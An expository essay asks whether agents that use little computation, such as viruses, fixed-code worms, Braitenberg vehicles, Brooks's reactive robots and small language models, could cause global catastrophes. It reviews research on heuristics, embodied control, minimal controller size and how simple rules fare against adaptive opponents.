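# Cheap heuristic agents as a source of catastrophic risk

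## What a cheap heuristic agent is

A cheap heuristic agent is a system that senses and acts, chooses its actions by simple rules that take little computation, and succeeds because those rules fit its surroundings. Examples include a virus, a computer worm with fixed code and, harmlessly, a thermostat. Most writing on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns machines that would use great computing power to outthink people. The question here is whether a system that does almost no computation, such as a program of a few hundred lines or a flying machine steered by a single rule, could do harm on the scale that people fear from superintelligence. Hardly anyone has written on exactly that question, so an answer has to draw on several bodies of research on other topics.

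### Agents, heuristics and surroundings

In computer science, an agent is anything that takes in information through sensors and acts on its environment. It doesn't need beliefs, plans or wishes. The simplest agents in the textbooks are reflex agents, which apply an "if this, then that" rule to the current sensor reading and ignore all earlier ones.

A heuristic is a decision rule that ignores part of the available information and does not search for the best option. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Simple heuristics*, describe one that sorts incoming heart attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes/no questions. One question is whether the patient is older than 62.5, so patients aged 63 and 90 get the same answer. The rule may stop after the first question, and it does not weigh or add up the answers. They say it is fast because it involves so little computation.

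It is better to define a heuristic without requiring that it succeed, because the same rule can do well in one place and badly in another. Some psychologists do include success in the definition. For example, Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier's definition, which *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* quotes, requires that the strategy lose little accuracy.

An organism can use heuristics without a brain. Gigerenzer (2021), in *Embodied Heuristics*, starts with the bacterium *E. coli*, which can either run in a straight line or tumble, which changes its course at random. It tumbles less when its sensors detect a rising concentration of food, and this brings it to food without a map of where the food is. His main example is the gaze heuristic, which baseball players use to catch a ball that is already high in the air. The player looks at the ball, runs, and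 adjusts running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. The player doesn't need to know the ball's speed and spin, the wind or the air resistance, as they would to calculate the ball's path. Engineers built the same rule into the Sidewinder air-to-air missile, which keeps a constant angle to a point of heat.

Such rules work because of environmental structure, which Todd and Gigerenzer (2007), in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, define as the useful patterns of information that a heuristic can exploit. For example, people who know little about tennis can predict that a player they have heard of will beat one they have not. For the men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, ranking players by how many of these novices recognized them predicted 72% of winners, compared with 69% for experts' ratings. The rule worked because people talk about successful players. If used to judge the size of cities,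 it would go wrong on Chernobyl, which is famous for its nuclear accident rather than its population.

Analyzing risk requires a somewhat wider notion of environmental structure than the psychologists use. Here it means any stable regularity in the surroundings that a rule can rely on without representing or computing it, which reduces the computation the agent has to do. Such regularities include patterns of information, but also the surface molecules that many human cells share and the flawed software that millions of computers run.

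### How much harm counts

Most of the literature follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". This definition sets no minimum amount of computing power, although most people expect a superintelligence to need a great deal. A cheap heuristic agent, by contrast, uses little computing power and may do one thing extremely well while being incapable of anything else.

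The usual definition of a global catastrophe comes from Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. They count an event that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, even if some region of the world escapes unharmed, but not one that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars. They deliberately leave the definition vague between those levels. Ten million deaths is therefore a clear case rather than a strict lower limit, though readers soon treated it as a limit. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, gives the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars "or more". From here on, "catastrophe" means an event that kills at least about ten million people or does comparable damage worldwide.

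Bostrom and Cirkovic's partial list of past catastrophes includes the Black Death, the Spanish flu and the smallpox that followed European colonists to the Americas. A bacterium caused the first and viruses caused the other two, and these pathogens do almost no computation. If pathogens count as cheap heuristic agents, then such agents have already caused catastrophes, and the open question is whether agents that people build could do the same. Most of the other entries are wars, famines and tyrannies, which were caused mainly by people acting on plans.

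According to the same book, much of the damage from many kinds of destructive event comes from second-order effects on social order, so an agent doesn't have to cause all of it itself. An agent that cuts off the supply of power or food, for example, need not kill anyone directly.

An existential catastrophe is far worse, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom and Cirkovic include the second part because people could survive but never recover. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) writes of threats to "the entire future of humanity". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers defining the term as human extinction alone and rejects that definition as inadequate.

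The difference between killing ten million people and causing extinction matters a good deal for agents that depend on being suited to their surroundings. Ten million deaths is about one person in eight hundred. To cause extinction, an agent would have to reach everybody, including people who live on remote islands, are immune, or have seen what is coming and changed their behaviour. An argument that an agent could kill ten million people may well not show that it could cause extinction.

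### Three senses of "cheap"

A heuristic agent can be "cheap" in three ways. It may need little computation and energy for each decision, its rules may have taken little search, training or evolution to produce, or the hardware that carries one copy may be inexpensive.

An agent can be cheap in one of these senses and expensive in another. A virus takes almost nothing to run, and a single particle is about as cheap as a body can be, but its rules came from a very long evolutionary search over an immense number of variants. The Sidewinder takes little to run, since it only has to hold an angle, but its body is expensive. The 1/N investment rule, which divides a sum equally among the available assets, is cheap in all three senses. A pocket calculator can carry it out, as Gigerenzer notes, yet the rule has outperformed a Nobel Prize-winning method for choosing portfolios.

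A simple rule can also be hard to find. Gigerenzer retells a historical analysis of British controllers who, at the start of the Second World War, used radar to direct fighters towards enemy bombers and kept missing their target of a 90% interception rate. Special calculating devices and more elaborate mathematics did not help. Then a commander showed that he could reach 90% by eye, and the chairman of a government scientific committee turned the commander's method into a fixed-angle rule that controllers could learn. The rule fits in a sentence, but the British needed trial and error to find it, and the German controllers, whose radar was better in several respects, seem never to have found it.

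A little arithmetic shows why the distinction matters. Let *D* be the design cost, *B* the body cost, *R* the running cost of a decision, *n* the number of copies and *k* the number of decisions that each copy makes. The whole population then costs

*D* + *n*(*B* + *kR*),

and one copy costs *D*/*n* + *B* + *kR*. As *n* grows, the share of the design cost that falls on each copy shrinks towards zero, while the other two terms stay where they are. A high design cost therefore limits who can make the first copy, but does little to limit how many there are afterwards. Body cost and running cost do limit numbers, unless somebody else pays them. This is the position of a computer worm, whose copies run on the victims' machines and electricity, and of a virus, which uses the materials and energy of the host's cells.

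The definition of a cheap heuristic agent refers only to running cost, so an agent with an expensive body or a long history of design can still qualify. But anyone assessing how dangerous it is, or who could stop it, also has to consider its body and design history.

### Hard cases

The table gives rough, comparative ratings of seven systems against the definition. "Adapts" means the system changes its own rules in response to what happens to it.

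| System | Running cost | Design cost | Body cost | Senses | Acts | Adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Negligible | Low | Low | Temperature | Switches heating | No |
| Landmine | Negligible | Low | Low | Pressure | Once | No |
| Virus | Negligible; the host pays | Very high (evolution) | Negligible | Barely: it binds to matching cells | Enters cells, which copy it | A particle no, a lineage yes |
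| Fixed-code computer worm | Low; victims pay | Low to moderate | None for its author | Finds vulnerable machines | Copies itself | No |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Obstacles, dirt | Moves and cleans | Slightly, if it maps rooms |
| Trading program | Usually low | Low to high | Low to moderate | Prices | Places orders | Some do |
| Small open-weight language model on a consumer device | Low beside large models, high beside the rest of this table | Very high (training) | Moderate | Only through added software | Only through added software | Within a session; its parameters stay fixed |

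The thermostat and the vacuum cleaner clearly meet the definition and are harmless. The definition describes only how a system chooses actions, and most systems that choose this way pose no threat. An argument that some are dangerous therefore has to rest on something more: large numbers of agents, a weapon, the ability to self-copy, or a position where a small action has large effects.

A landmine is a doubtful example of an agent. It makes one measurement and takes one action, so one could reasonably call it a trap instead. It also relies on a person to fit it to its surroundings by burying it where other people will walk. But it shows that a device needs very little sensing to kill. It responds only to weight, so it cannot distinguish a soldier from a child.

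It is hard to decide whether to count a single virus particle or its whole lineage as the agent. A particle follows fixed chemistry and learns nothing, but the lineage adapts because copies vary and the variants that spread best become common. Here, "agent" and "body cost" refer to the single copy, and adaptation at the level of the population is a separate property that only some cheap agents have. A computer worm with fixed code lacks it because each copy is the same as the last until a programmer rewrites it, though worms that carry or call on an AI model are beginning to change that.

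Only some trading programs are cheap heuristic agents. A program that divides its money equally among N assets (the 1/N rule), or sells whenever a price falls below a set level, clearly qualifies, but one that runs a large learned model and searches among thousands of possible trades does not.

The small language model is the least clear example of a cheap heuristic agent. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set by training, are public, so anyone can run it on their own hardware. It becomes an agent only when other software feeds it information and carries out what it proposes. Its rules are also not simple in the way the gaze heuristic is. A model with a billion parameters performs about two billion arithmetic operations for each word fragment it produces, while a thermostat makes one comparison.

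The language model is therefore a borderline case, because it takes little computing power to run but a great deal to train. A great deal also went into the virus's design, but nobody spent computing power on it, whereas the model's abilities come from earlier computing on a large scale. If a small model on a laptop caused a catastrophe, this would show that a dangerous agent can need little computing power when it acts, but not that great computing power was unnecessary to create it.

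### Where the question comes from

The question of whether cheap heuristic agents could cause a catastrophe comes from a remark by the philosopher Vincent Müller, who edited several of the first academic volumes on the risks of AI. His introduction to *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contrasts an "existential risks" tradition with the ordinary ethics of AI. In the existential risks tradition, he writes, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) disposes of consciousness and mental content in a footnote, and "embodied cognition is not mentioned at all". Embodied cognition is the view that intelligent behaviour depends on the body and its surroundings as well as on internal processing. If that view is right, the computation inside an agent is a poor guide to what the agent can do.

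The same editorial criticises predictions that equate intelligence with computing power. Müller directs this criticism at forecasts of a technological "singularity", like those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, rather than at Bostrom. He had made it two years earlier in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (Müller 2014), which does not include the remark about embodied cognition. In a third introduction, *New developments in the philosophy of AI* (Müller 2016), he describes how AI and cognitive science have drifted apart and expects the question of embodiment to become urgent again.

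Müller cites embodied cognition as one reason to think that AI is unlikely to reach full agency, and so as a check on confident predictions about superintelligence. He does not argue that cheap heuristic agents are dangerous. But he also holds that intelligence is not a simple property with a one-dimensional measure, which leaves room for an agent that would come near the bottom of any general ranking and still be formidable at one task in the right surroundings. None of his three introductions goes on to infer that such an agent could kill ten million people. That inference depends first on how much of an agent's work its surroundings can take over, and then on how little capability would be enough for a catastrophe.

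## How an environment can replace computation

An agent's surroundings can replace much of the computation it would otherwise need to do. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave the best-known example, an ant walking home across a beach, in the 1969 chapter *The Psychology of Thinking*. The ant climbs a small dune at an angle, goes around a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Its path is a series of irregular segments with a rough overall direction. Simon suggested that a friend who saw only a sketch of the path might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope or of a boat sailing upwind among islands.

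Simon attributes the complexity of an ant's path across a beach to the beach rather than the ant. The ant knows roughly where home is and deals with each obstacle when it gets there. A machine of the same size with a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around whatever it can't cross, should leave a similar path. Like the ant, it would be easy to trap in a long detour because it wouldn't look ahead.

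Simon then made the same claim about human thought, but only after counting a person's memory as part of the environment rather than the organism. This weakens the claim as evidence about agents that use little computation, because an agent with a large store of knowledge has to find the right item in it, which can take a lot of computation.

### Pursuit with two wires

In his book *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined carts so simple that one can follow every step by hand. One of them has a light sensor at each front corner and a motor on each of its two wheels. One wire runs from the left sensor to the right motor, and another from the right sensor to the left motor. The more light a sensor receives, the faster the motor it is wired to turns.

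Let *l* and *r* be the light at the left and right sensors, *c* the strength of the wires and *w* the distance between the wheels. The right wheel then runs at speed *cl* and the left wheel at speed *cr*, so the cart turns left at a rate of

*c*(*l* − *r*)/*w*.

Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left. The left sensor is nearer to it, so *l* is larger than *r*, the right wheel runs faster and the cart turns left. As the turn brings the lamp to the middle, the difference between *l* and *r* shrinks to zero and the cart drives straight. If it turns too far, *r* becomes larger than *l* and the cart swings back. As it gets closer, both sensors receive more light, so the cart speeds up until it hits the lamp. If somebody moves the lamp to one side, the difference reappears and the cart follows.

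With uncrossed wires, the cart turns away from the lamp instead. *Ch6 Braitenberg Vehicles*, a chapter from a robotics course, explains both versions. Braitenberg called the uncrossed cart's behaviour fear and the crossed cart's aggression, but these words describe how the behaviour looks to an observer. Swarthmore College's *Cogs1 Spring 2007* (2007) quotes his warning that people are tempted to use psychological language about such machines, although the machines contain nothing that their builders didn't put there.

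The cart pursues its target without storing the target's position, estimating its speed or predicting where it will go. It doesn't need to because light weakens with distance and travels in straight lines, and because the two sensors sit apart. The rule fails when the light no longer guides the cart to its target, as when a wall blocks the lamp or a brighter lamp elsewhere diverts the cart.

### Robots without a central model

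In the 1980s, most mobile robots built a model of the room from their sensor readings, planned a route through the model and then moved. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots that skipped the first two steps. He argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and complete, so a robot can sense the part it needs when it needs it.

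Brooks built his robots in layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces some behaviour by itself. A higher layer can briefly block or replace the signals of a lower one. In Tom and Jerry, two toy cars, the lowest layer steered away from obstacles and stopped the car if something was too close ahead. The second layer made the car wander. The third steered towards anything that moved and switched off the wandering in the meantime. Together, the layers made the car chase moving objects and stop before hitting them, though no part of the program described a chase. Each car had four sensors that gave only yes-or-no readings, and its whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates that could run at a few hundred steps per second.

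Squirt, a robot weighing about 50 grams, hid in dark places. When it heard a noise, it waited for a few minutes of silence and then moved towards where the noise had come from. Its program took up 1,300 bytes.

A larger robot, Herbert, collected empty soda cans from people's desks. Its behaviour modules sent no messages to one another. One module drove the robot until its arm was in front of a can. The arm's modules started the reach when they detected that the wheels had stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it.

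Herbert needed more computation than Tom and Jerry, mainly because a can is harder to detect than an obstacle. It collected a depth image of 256 by 32 points every second, and its four processors could each execute about 30 instructions per point, or about a million instructions per second in total for vision alone. Brooks's approach removed the computation needed for a central model and a plan, but a robot still has to detect the objects relevant to its task, which takes less computation when they stand out more.

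### Bodies and traces

A body can replace a controller altogether. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described the passive dynamic walker, a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a gentle slope with no motor, sensor or computer. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) explains that people walk partly the same way. A person has to control a leg actively while it bears weight, but gravity and the leg's shape and weight produce most of its swing.

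Honda's humanoid robot Asimo takes the opposite approach and sets the angle of every joint precisely. It uses about sixteen times as much energy to walk as a person does, although it is shorter and lighter, according to a comparison by the philosopher Andy Clark that *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* reports. Clark attributes the difference to this style of control. McGeer's walker is efficient but works in few settings. The slope supplies its energy, so it can't cross level ground, and it can't step over a stone.

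Agents can also change their surroundings in ways that guide what other agents do next. Biologists call this stigmergy, and the standard example is termite building. In the classic account, each worker drops scented pellets of soil and is more likely to drop one where the scent is already strong. The first pellets land roughly at random. Where a few happen to fall together, the stronger scent leads more workers to drop soil there, and a pillar grows. Biologists still dispute how much of this is due to the scent and how much to the shape and dampness of the surface. Either way, the workers respond to what earlier workers have built, and none of them needs a plan of the nest.

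Traces let large numbers of agents coordinate with little computation. Coordinating 1,000 agents in pairs would involve 499,500 pairs, and doubling the group would roughly quadruple that number. An agent that responds only to the trace in front of it does the same small amount of work however large the group is. But the method has no safeguard against a bad trace. Army ants that lose contact with their colony sometimes follow one another's scent in a circle until they die.

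### How small a controller can be

The examples so far show that some controllers can be tiny. Montúfar and colleagues worked out a way to calculate in advance how small a controller can be. Their model has two parts, a controller and a world that includes the agent's body. At each step, the sensors turn the state of the world into a reading, the controller turns the reading into a motor command, and the command changes the state of the world. Chance can affect all three stages. The controller's policy is a table that gives the probability of each command for each reading. Learning can change the policy, but the sensors, the body and the physics stay fixed.

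Such a table soon becomes enormous. A robot with *n* sensors and *m* motors that are each either on or off has 2ⁿ possible readings and 2ᵐ possible commands. For each reading the table needs 2ᵐ − 1 numbers, because the probabilities add up to one and the last follows from the others. An unrestricted policy therefore has

2ⁿ(2ᵐ − 1)

parameters. With four sensors and four motors this is 16 × 15 = 240. With ten of each it is 1,024 × 1,023, or 1,047,552, and one more sensor doubles it.

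Most of these numbers make no difference to what the robot does, because some sensor readings never occur and many commands have the same effect. A robot's knee, for example, can only move a little way in one step, whatever the command. Montúfar and colleagues treat two policies as equivalent if they lead to the same sequence of events in the world. They define the embodied behaviour dimension, *d*, as the number of independent ways that changing the policy can change what happens. They prove that a family of policies with only *d* adjustable numbers can always approximate every behaviour the robot is capable of, as closely as one likes. They also show that *d* is at most the number of independent patterns in the sensors' responses multiplied by the number of independent differences that the commands make.

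The reduction is easy to calculate in their example of an agent in a maze with 400 positions. The agent has two eyes that can each report one of eight values, which is equivalent to six on/off sensors with 64 combined readings. But the readings depend only on which of the four neighbouring sides are walls, so only 15 of the 64 ever occur. To complete the example, suppose that the agent has six on/off motors, and that the 64 possible commands have only five effects (a step in one of four directions, or no movement). An unrestricted policy has 64 × 63 = 4,032 parameters. But the agent's behaviour depends only on the probabilities of the five effects for each of the 15 readings. Four numbers fix each set of five probabilities, so *d* is at most 15 × 4 = 60.

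The family with *d* parameters has to match the exact physics of the robot, which a designer may not know. Montúfar and colleagues therefore prove a second result for a general type of neural network, the conditional restricted Boltzmann machine. In this network a layer of hidden on/off units links the sensors to the motors. To imitate every possible policy, it needs at least

(2ⁿ(2ᵐ − 1) − *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

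hidden units, a number that grows exponentially with the sensors and motors. To produce every possible behaviour, it needs no more than *s* + *d* − 1, where *s* is the number of readings that actually occur. In the maze this means at most 74 hidden units, compared with at least 310 for an unrestricted policy. A designer who wants only certain behaviours can count just the readings and differences that arise in them.

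The researchers tested the second result on a simulated robot with six legs and twelve joints. They recorded each joint's angle as one of 16 values, which takes four on/off units, so the network had 48 inputs and 48 outputs. An unrestricted policy with that many inputs and outputs has about 8 × 10²⁸ parameters, and a network would need at least 8 × 10²⁶ hidden units to imitate all such policies. The researchers wanted only one gait, in which the robot moves three legs at a time. They recorded it for 100,000 steps and dropped the rarest readings until 80% of the data was left. This left 63 different readings, and *d* was 3, so 63 + 3 − 1 = 65 hidden units should be enough.

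The researchers then trained 100 networks at each size from one to 100 hidden units and ran each network ten times. The recorded gait carried the robot 20.6 metres in 30 seconds. The best networks came close to that distance at around 65 hidden units, and larger ones did little better. The abstract of the 2014 preprint described the predicted size as "tight", but the published abstract describes it only as close to the minimum. The more cautious wording is better because the prediction depends on the 80% cut-off, which the researchers chose by judgement, although they did so before seeing the results.

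The fall from 10²⁶ hidden units to 65 exaggerates what the body contributes. Much of the reduction comes from limiting the robot to a single gait, since the larger number is for every policy. About 65 units is the right size for this type of network, but an even simpler controller can make the robot walk. The researchers had produced the original gait with plain sine waves that used no sensors.

A more important limit is that the controller in the main theorems has no memory, so "every possible behaviour" means every behaviour an agent can produce by reacting to its current reading. The theorems therefore show that reactive behaviour can require little computation when few readings occur and few commands make a difference, but not that reacting is enough for any particular task.

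The mathematics applies to software environments as well as physical ones, since a program also takes readings and issues commands. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposes operating systems and databases as real environments for studying agents. Software may suit agents that do little computation better than a physical environment such as a beach, because millions of computers respond to the same command in exactly the same way.

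### Kirsh's objection

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh made the main objection to Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991). He accepted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but he doubted that this was true of 97% of human activity, which is how Kirsh summarized Brooks's view.

Kirsh first asked when an agent can simply react instead of thinking ahead. A player can do this with a jigsaw puzzle, because the edges that determine whether a piece fits are already visible, and a correctly placed piece never spoils a later move. In general, an agent can just react if it can perceive enough cues from where it is and the actions those cues suggest don't have bad effects later that it can't undo.

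He then listed activities that don't meet these conditions. Some require predicting what other agents will do, or taking precautions against dangers that are still out of sight. Others require following a new recipe, taking advice, or solving a problem such as how much paper will cover a parcel. The last group is creative activity, including much of language use. Even making tea for guests combines the two kinds of control. Pouring and stirring can be reactive, but someone first has to work out how many cups are needed, which they can't do just by looking at the cups.

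For example, a robot might pass a red or green lamp and later reach a junction that always looks the same. It should turn left if the lamp was green and right if it was red. If the two colours are equally common, a controller that reacts only to the junction can't be right more than half the time, however large it is. One bit of memory solves the problem. If the robot must distinguish every combination of ten earlier lamps to choose the right action, it needs ten bits, because there are 1,024 combinations.

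So a task about something absent may need only a little representation. Kirsh conceded that simple machines with internal states could cope with a simple future. The computation needed rises steeply when an agent has to compare many possible futures. With ten options at each step, there are a million possible six-step plans, and a plan that looks good after two steps may fail at the sixth.

Brooks didn't reply to Kirsh directly, but he had a general answer to people who said his robots could never do particular things. He wrote that nobody complains that a medical expert system can't climb mountains, and that his approach should be allowed to progress step by step like any other. He also denied ruling out all internal representation. The historical review *Intelligence without Representation* quotes a later passage in which he accepted "representations which are partial models of the world"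 and rejected only traditional representations and explicit representations of goals.

His strongest evidence was a robot called Toto, which built a map without a central store. Each time Toto recognized a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, one small unit of its program became the marker for that place and linked itself to the units for neighbouring places. When someone pressed a button for a destination, a signal spread through the links from that place's unit and guided the robot there. Toto shows that a layered robot can deal with places it can't currently see, but it does so with an internal representation of them, which Kirsh said such tasks require. Toto's map makes that representation look less computationally demanding than Kirsh's argument suggests.

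### How far reactive control has scaled

Later work has mostly confirmed that reactive control is good at movement and poor at planning. Walknet, a controller modelled on insects, lets six-legged robots walk over unpredictable ground using only touch and movement sensors. Its developers added an internal model of the body to let it plan ahead, as *How and to what end may consciousness contribute to action* describes. Insects seem to spread control widely through the nervous system. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* uses a wiring diagram of an insect's nervous system to reconsider the classical theory that a central executive in the brain selects every action.

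The most successful commercial use of Brooks's ideas was probably the robot vacuum cleaner. The early Roomba, from a company he co-founded, covered a floor by spiralling, following walls and turning when it bumped into things. These simple rules were enough because a floor is flat and enclosed, and cleaning the same spot twice does no harm. Later models added maps, which let them cover a home more systematically and return to where they had stopped.

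For more general tasks, robotics moved towards more computation. *Self-Organized Behavior Generation for Musculoskeletal Robots* credits recent progress to better materials, motors and control theory, but above all to the enormous growth in computing power. Robots meant to handle unfamiliar objects on spoken instructions now run large neural networks. In February 2025 the American company Figure described Helix, a two-part controller for its humanoid robots. A model with seven billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction several times a second, and a network with 80 million parameters adjusts the upper body's movements 200 times a second. In January 2026 the company added a third network, even smaller and faster, for balance and coordination of the whole body.

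This division resembles Brooks's layers in that the fastest control is also the simplest. But even 80 million parameters is far more than 256 logic gates, partly because the designers want one robot to do many things in many homes, so they can't tune it to a few reliable cues. A robot that only had to move towards warm objects would still need almost no computation.

### Which tasks are cheap

How much computation an agent needs for control depends on the match between the task and its surroundings, so the same task can take much more computation in one place than in another. The table shows how the theorem and Kirsh's conditions apply to several kinds of task.

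| Task | What makes it possible | Can a cheap agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approach a source of light, heat or a chemical | The signal gets stronger nearer the source | Yes |
| Walk on suitable ground | Gravity and the shape of the legs | Yes, with the right body |
| Build something together with many others | Traces that earlier agents left | Yes |
| Act on something seen earlier | Stored information | Yes, if there are few things to store |
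| Return to a place that is out of sight | A map, a trail or landmarks | Usually, in a small area |
| Choose a long series of steps that affect one another | Planning | Only if someone has worked out the steps beforehand |
| Outwit an opponent who reasons | A model of the opponent | Not in general |
| Recover from a failure that nobody foresaw | Understanding why the failure happened | Only by luck |

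The boundary between tasks that take little computation and tasks that take a lot can shift, partly because some of the work can be done before the agent acts. Kirsh notes that an agent facing a task with distant consequences must either reason about them or be "pre-tuned to the future". A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn doesn't have to understand winter, because evolution has already tuned its behaviour to the seasons. Similarly, a programmer can work out a long series of steps once and write them as fixed rules. Following the rules then takes little computation, though designing them may take a lot of work. The rules work as long as the world stays the way the programmer expected.

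A large number of agents can also make up for a lack of foresight. Kirsh was writing about a single creature, for which one irreversible mistake may be fatal, but a population can survive the loss of most of its members. If each agent has one chance in a thousand of avoiding every dead end, 10,000 agents will almost certainly include at least one that succeeds, provided that their chances are independent. Identical agents in identical surroundings don't have independent chances, though, because whatever stops one of them will stop the rest.

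## Simple rules against opponents who adapt

A rule that ignores information can predict better than a complex model that uses all of it. A complex model has more to learn from its data, so chance patterns in a small sample mislead it more. Statisticians show this by splitting a prediction's expected error into parts. Suppose *y* is the quantity to predict, and that it equals a true value *f* plus random noise with variance σ². A model learns from a sample of past cases and predicts *g*, but another sample would have led it to a different *g*. Averaged over all possible samples, the expected squared error is

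E[(*y* − *g*)²] = (E[*g*] − *f*)² + E[(*g* − E[*g*])²] + σ².

The squared bias, (E[*g*] − *f*)², measures how far the average prediction is from the truth. The variance, E[(*g* − E[*g*])²], measures how much the predictions differ from one sample to the next. No model can reduce the noise, σ². Simple rules usually have more bias and less variance than complex models.

For example, suppose trips on two bus routes last 30 and 32 minutes on average, each with a variance of 36 (a standard deviation of six minutes). One method predicts the next trip by averaging past trips on the same route. The other averages past trips on both routes together, so its predictions centre on 31 minutes, one minute from each route's average.

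| Past trips per route | Method | Squared bias | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Separate averages | 0 | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| 4 | One average | 1 | 4.5 | 36 | 41.5 |
| 100 | Separate averages | 0 | 0.36 | 36 | 36.36 |
| 100 | One average | 1 | 0.18 | 36 | 37.18 |

Ignoring the route works better than accounting for it with four past trips per route, equally well with 18, and worse with 100. If the routes differed by ten minutes instead of two, ignoring the route would be worse even with one past trip on each.

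### Take-the-best

In the 1990s Gigerenzer and the psychologist Daniel Goldstein tested a rule called take-the-best for judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The rule uses yes/no cues, such as whether a city is the national capital, has a team in the top football league or has a university. It ranks the cues by how often each has pointed to the larger city when two cities differed on it. It then goes down the list, stops at the first cue on which the cities differ, and picks the city that cue favours.

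*How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1999) extended the test to 20 datasets on subjects such as house prices and school drop-out rates. Each method learned from half of the objects in a dataset and then compared pairs from the other half. Multiple regression, which weighs and adds up all the cues, was right 77% of the time on the objects it had learned from, compared with 75% for take-the-best. On new objects, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%, although take-the-best used an average of only 2.4 cues out of 7.7.

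Lower variance explains part of this result. The rest comes from the datasets, in which take-the-best often has no more bias than a linear model. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, list three conditions, any one of which is enough for this:

- Each cue carries more weight than all the later ones together, as with weights of 4, 2 and 1, so the later cues can never reverse the decision.
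- One object beats the other on every cue.
- One object's running total of cues never falls behind the other's. If A scores yes, no, yes and B scores no, yes, no, A's totals are 1, 1, 2 and B's are 0, 1, 1. A then wins under any set of weights that decrease down the list.

The computer scientist Özgür Şimşek looked for these conditions in 51 real datasets and found them very common. In the median dataset, a rule like take-the-best did as well as linear regression in about 90% of cases.

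Critics mainly argue that take-the-best's lead depends on having little data, because variance shrinks as a sample grows but bias remains. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors*, found that simple rules lost their advantage over ordinary regression with larger training samples. They also showed that take-the-best is the extreme case of a family of statistical models, and that models between that extreme and ordinary regression did best in all their simulations. These intermediate models give weak cues a little weight, which on this view is a less crude way to avoid trusting them too much than ignoring them.

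Defenders of heuristics reply that real decisions are messier than these simulations. In *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, Fu and Sridharan (2026) object that the Bayesian account covers only some basic heuristics and makes strong assumptions about what the decision-maker knows of the possible states and outcomes. The critics of heuristics are probably right about large, stable datasets. But the dispute is over a few percentage points, and for an agent that could do harm, it matters more that a rule using two or three cues performs almost as well as a method using all of them.

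### When the surroundings respond

Change alone does not make a simple rule fail, and can even give it an advantage over a complex model. Katsikopoulos and colleagues (2021) tested a rule which predicts that flu will account for the same share of doctor visits as in the latest week on record. The rule predicted more accurately than Google Flu Trends, which used a huge number of web searches. People's search habits had changed, and this reduced the accuracy of a model based on old searches more than that of a rule based only on the latest figure.

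Unlike other sources of change, an opponent chooses the change that does the rule the most damage. The Sidewinder missile steers towards heat, so pilots began to drop burning flares to draw it away. A missile following a flare could not correct its course in flight. Engineers had to design a new sensor that could tell a flare from an engine, which took far longer than dropping a flare.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected to the whole research programme on heuristics because he expected simple rules to fail whenever the environment contains competitors who respond. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2021), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, quote his remark that "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another."

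Hertwig and colleagues answer him with a computer tournament that Spiliopoulos and Hertwig ran in 2020. Ten strategies played two-player games in which both players choose once, at the same time, and each player's payoff depends on both choices. The researchers created 969 environments by varying the number of available actions from 2 to 20, how far the players' interests conflicted, and how many of the payoffs were hidden. One simple strategy, Level-1, ignores the opponent's payoffs and picks the action with the highest average payoff for itself. If one action yields 6, 1 or 2 depending on the opponent's choice and another always yields 4, Level-1 picks the second, because the first averages only 3.

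Level-1 did better than the Nash equilibrium strategy, the standard solution in game theory, on all three of the researchers' measures of success. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The equilibrium strategy is therefore the best reply to an opponent who also plays it, but it may not be the best reply to anyone else. Level-1 also handled hidden payoffs better.

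The tournament shows that a simple rule can do well against strategic opponents, but it leaves out the most important factor in an attack, the opponent's ability to adapt. Every game was played once, so no opponent could study Level-1 and prepare for it. Someone who knew an agent used Level-1 could predict its choice in every game.

Even against an opponent who adapts, a simple agent can avoid being outguessed by choosing at random. Suppose an intruder picks one of two doors and a guard can watch only one. An intruder who returns to the door that worked last time, and switches after a failure, will soon lose to a guard who notices the pattern. An intruder who flips a coin gets past half the time, however clever the guard is. The guard's best response is to block one door and watch the other. People under attack can similarly close a border, disconnect a network or change the software, removing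 the regularity the rule depends on.

Competition can also produce regularities that last. In a model described by Hertwig and colleagues, competitors move freely between places that each hold *m* items of size *s*. They spread out until their number *n* in each place is proportional to the total amount there, *ms*. Each competitor's chance of getting an item is proportional to *m*/*n*, and therefore to 1/*s*, so bigger prizes are harder to win. A person can then estimate the chance of winning a bet from its price *l* and prize *g* as *l*/(*l* + *g*), which is 1% for a price of 1 and a prize of 99. The competitors' behaviour makes this rule work, but only once they have settled, so it can be badly wrong in a new market or while people are still changing their behaviour.

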